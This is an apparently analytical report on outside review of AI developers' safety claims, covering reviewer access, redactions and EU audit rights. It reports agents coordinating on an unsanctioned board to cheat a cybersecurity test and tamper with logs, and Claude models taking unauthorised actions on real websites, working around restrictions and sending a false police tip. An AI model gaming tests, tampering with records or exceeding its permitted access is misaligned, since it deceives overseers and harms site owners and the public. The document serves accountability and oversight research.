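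*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, agents developed a universal cheat for the cybersecurity test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept cheats, which included some attempts to tamper with logs. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

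Prompting ChatGPT could not have produced these findings. But *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the terms were narrow. The investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would behave the same way again. OpenAI had also defined which days counted as the incident, so a report could be right about those seven days and still miss a similar episode in June.

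The investigation still had the advantage of using the agents' own messages as evidence of what they had done, whereas Jurkovic and her colleagues, reviewing Anthropic's report, had only the company's account of its monitoring. Neither was designed to check whether a promised improvement had been made. The Decoder describes a METR proposal that would come closer. Companies would log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers would investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation.

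### Anthropic's suspended internet access

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the evaluations were supposed to place Claude in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

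Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR's outside review discovered a set that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case of similar or worse severity. An outside reviewer would want to know how often Claude misses such a case in another Claude model's transcript.

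Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had meanwhile listed changes the company made in the month after its first disclosure. On 9 October, Anthropic made a further disclosure in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

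A customer cannot confirm by testing Claude that Anthropic disconnected its evaluations from the web, because the public product may still search the web and would behave the same either way.

The owners of the affected websites have some evidence, because a web server normally logs the time of each request, the network address it came from and the page requested, but they may not realise what that evidence shows. In July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police already had the tip, but nothing suggests they knew an AI model had written it before Anthropic told them.

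A website owner who knows the date and network address of one such visit can search for others and check whether they stopped after 9 October. This would be weak evidence. Claude also visits websites for customers, so a later request might not come from an evaluation, and an evaluation could use a different address. A small group of owners would also see very little of the internet. If stray evaluation traffic still reached one website in 10,000, thirty owners who pooled their logs would have about a 0.3% chance of including an affected site. A company that handles traffic for a million websites would handle about 100 affected ones, but it could identify them only if Anthropic published the addresses or labeled the requests.

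A reviewer with inside access could run a much better test by setting up a web server, trying to reach it from Anthropic's evaluation environments at random times, and checking whether any request arrives. Reading the network settings would not be enough, because in the July cases the company believed the environment was closed when it was open. The promise also covers only internal evaluations, so a suspension at Anthropic would not affect tests run elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in its own testing, where the model took unauthorised actions.

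### Who controls the review

All of these reviews took place because the developer agreed to them, but the terms differed a good deal. A third case is METR's longest stay at Anthropic, which ended in October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for more than eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

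| | Anthropic: misalignment | OpenAI: Hugging Face attack | Anthropic: research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal risk report only | Records of agents' behaviour, seven agreed questions | Interviews and internal data |
| Time on site | None reported | Six days | Over eleven weeks |
| Company's power over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction | Redaction |
| What the company removed | Nothing | Nothing important, except where noted | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

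The last row more likely reflects reviewers' greater access than greater secrecy at Anthropic, because reviewers who see more have more to redact. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, but these disclosures show them where they are doing so.

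METR (2026) went further in its review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the five passages that Anthropic intended to cut and commented on whether each cut was appropriate. When a company won't let readers see a passage, an outsider's opinion on the reason for hiding it is the best substitute.

The reviewer's financial ties to the company are a smaller problem here than in some of the earlier cases. Meta pays the firm that reviews its housing advertisements, and Microsoft hired the law firm that investigated its work for Israel. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the speed-up assessment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

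Dependence on access is harder to avoid. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the independence rules for accountants.

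The objection about authority is correct, however well METR behaves. The record on independence is more mixed than Gyges allows. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate", which a reviewer that only wanted to please the company would hardly have done. But published criticism doesn't reveal what a reviewer held back. METR also ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a process that included negotiated redactions and let companies withdraw without public notice, and some unflattering claims did not reach the final text. A company that can withdraw quietly has some power over the report's tone even if it never asks for a change.

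METR sometimes does return to check. Anthropic's February report argued that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the section making this argument, one of the original and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. It promised another if the public version differed in important ways. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that, even after the expected changes, the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Returning reviewers also have to check whether the standard has changed, because Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between the February and August reports.

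On 15 October Anthropic announced better terms for outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access like that of employees, and evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can no longer veto findings. It can still require redactions in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, as Anthropic can. Anthropic aims to have a proposal ready by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators' funding, access and independence.

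### Levels of assurance, and what can replace access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four assurance levels in January 2026 to help readers distinguish between reviews that are all called independent, whether they last six days or eleven weeks. The levels range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews so far have all been time-limited, and most relied on records that the company supplied. Permanent access for a METR team would make continuous checking possible, but would not by itself protect against deception, because a company that sets up the team's accounts can also decide what those accounts can access.

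Goyal and colleagues cite another proposal, which grades access by how much of the model the evaluator can see, what the evaluator learns about training data and safety measures, and how long the evaluation lasts. Companies resist the deeper levels of access to protect trade secrets and private data. So in November 2026 the three researchers asked whether an auditor could make up for shallow access with more queries or more computing power.

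They replaced the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information from the audited model and estimates the answer to an audit question. They varied how deep into the model the probe's access went, how many queries it had, and how large it was. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only outputs. At higher levels it received the numerical scores behind the outputs, and then the model's hidden layers, from last to first. If a probe with deep access and few queries does as well as one with shallow access and many, the auditor can trade one resource for the other.

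| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and computing |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to another input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Deep access, especially to early layers |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four large language models | The first hidden layer of access; queries and computing helped modestly |

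The first result makes sense statistically, because a gap between two groups is a difference between two averages, which an auditor can estimate from outputs alone. With acceptance rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap falls from about 10 percentage points with 50 queries per group to about one point with 5,000. But more outputs do not help much against a developer that swaps the answers, because each swapped answer is a genuine output of the same model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had proved something similar.

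Deeper access did not always help with types of lies that were absent from the probe's training data, but more computing power still did. This is a reason not to treat full access as a guarantee. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective in the model, while a team with only API access did not.

The classifiers in the study were tiny, with five input features, and the researchers trained the probes on examples with known answers, which real auditors rarely have. The study also leaves out documentation and logs, although the researchers say the method could include them. For most claimed changes, those records are the evidence that matters. For example, an auditor with unlimited queries to Claude and access to all its weights still couldn't tell whether Anthropic's evaluations are connected to the internet.

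How often reviews happen matters as well as how thorough they are. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing companies periodically instead of reviewing single models. Periodic assessment suits practices that a company can change between releases, such as monitoring.

### Access by right in the European Union

In Europe, some outside access no longer depends on the developer's invitation. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, which for ChatGPT is December 2026.

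Each year, OpenAI must then assess the serious risks its service poses to society and pay for an independent audit. The Act settles several points that METR has to negotiate. The company must give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and their fee must not depend on the result. If the auditors find a failing, the company has a month to say what it will do about their recommendations or justify doing something else. It may remove confidential information from the published report, but regulators receive the complete text. The first audit of ChatGPT may not become public until late 2027 or early 2028.

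Researchers can apply for internal data through the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study either systemic risks in the EU or the company's measures against those risks. The company can object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In principle, researchers could use this route to test a claim like OpenAI's estimate that undesired answers about self-harm had fallen by 65%.

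Whether they could do so in practice depends on which parts of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Act defines a search engine by its searches of websites, and the European user figures OpenAI published under the Act were for ChatGPT's search function. Answers that draw on web searches therefore fit the definition well. A long conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT never searches the web fits it much less well, so OpenAI could argue that it doesn't have to provide the data. The API fits the definition even less.

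A legal duty to assess risks also does not guarantee that a company assesses the right ones. X's three annual reports, for example, left out Grok. The Act covers only services offered to the public, so reviewers still need the company's consent or a court order to examine OpenAI's agents in their test environments or Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff.
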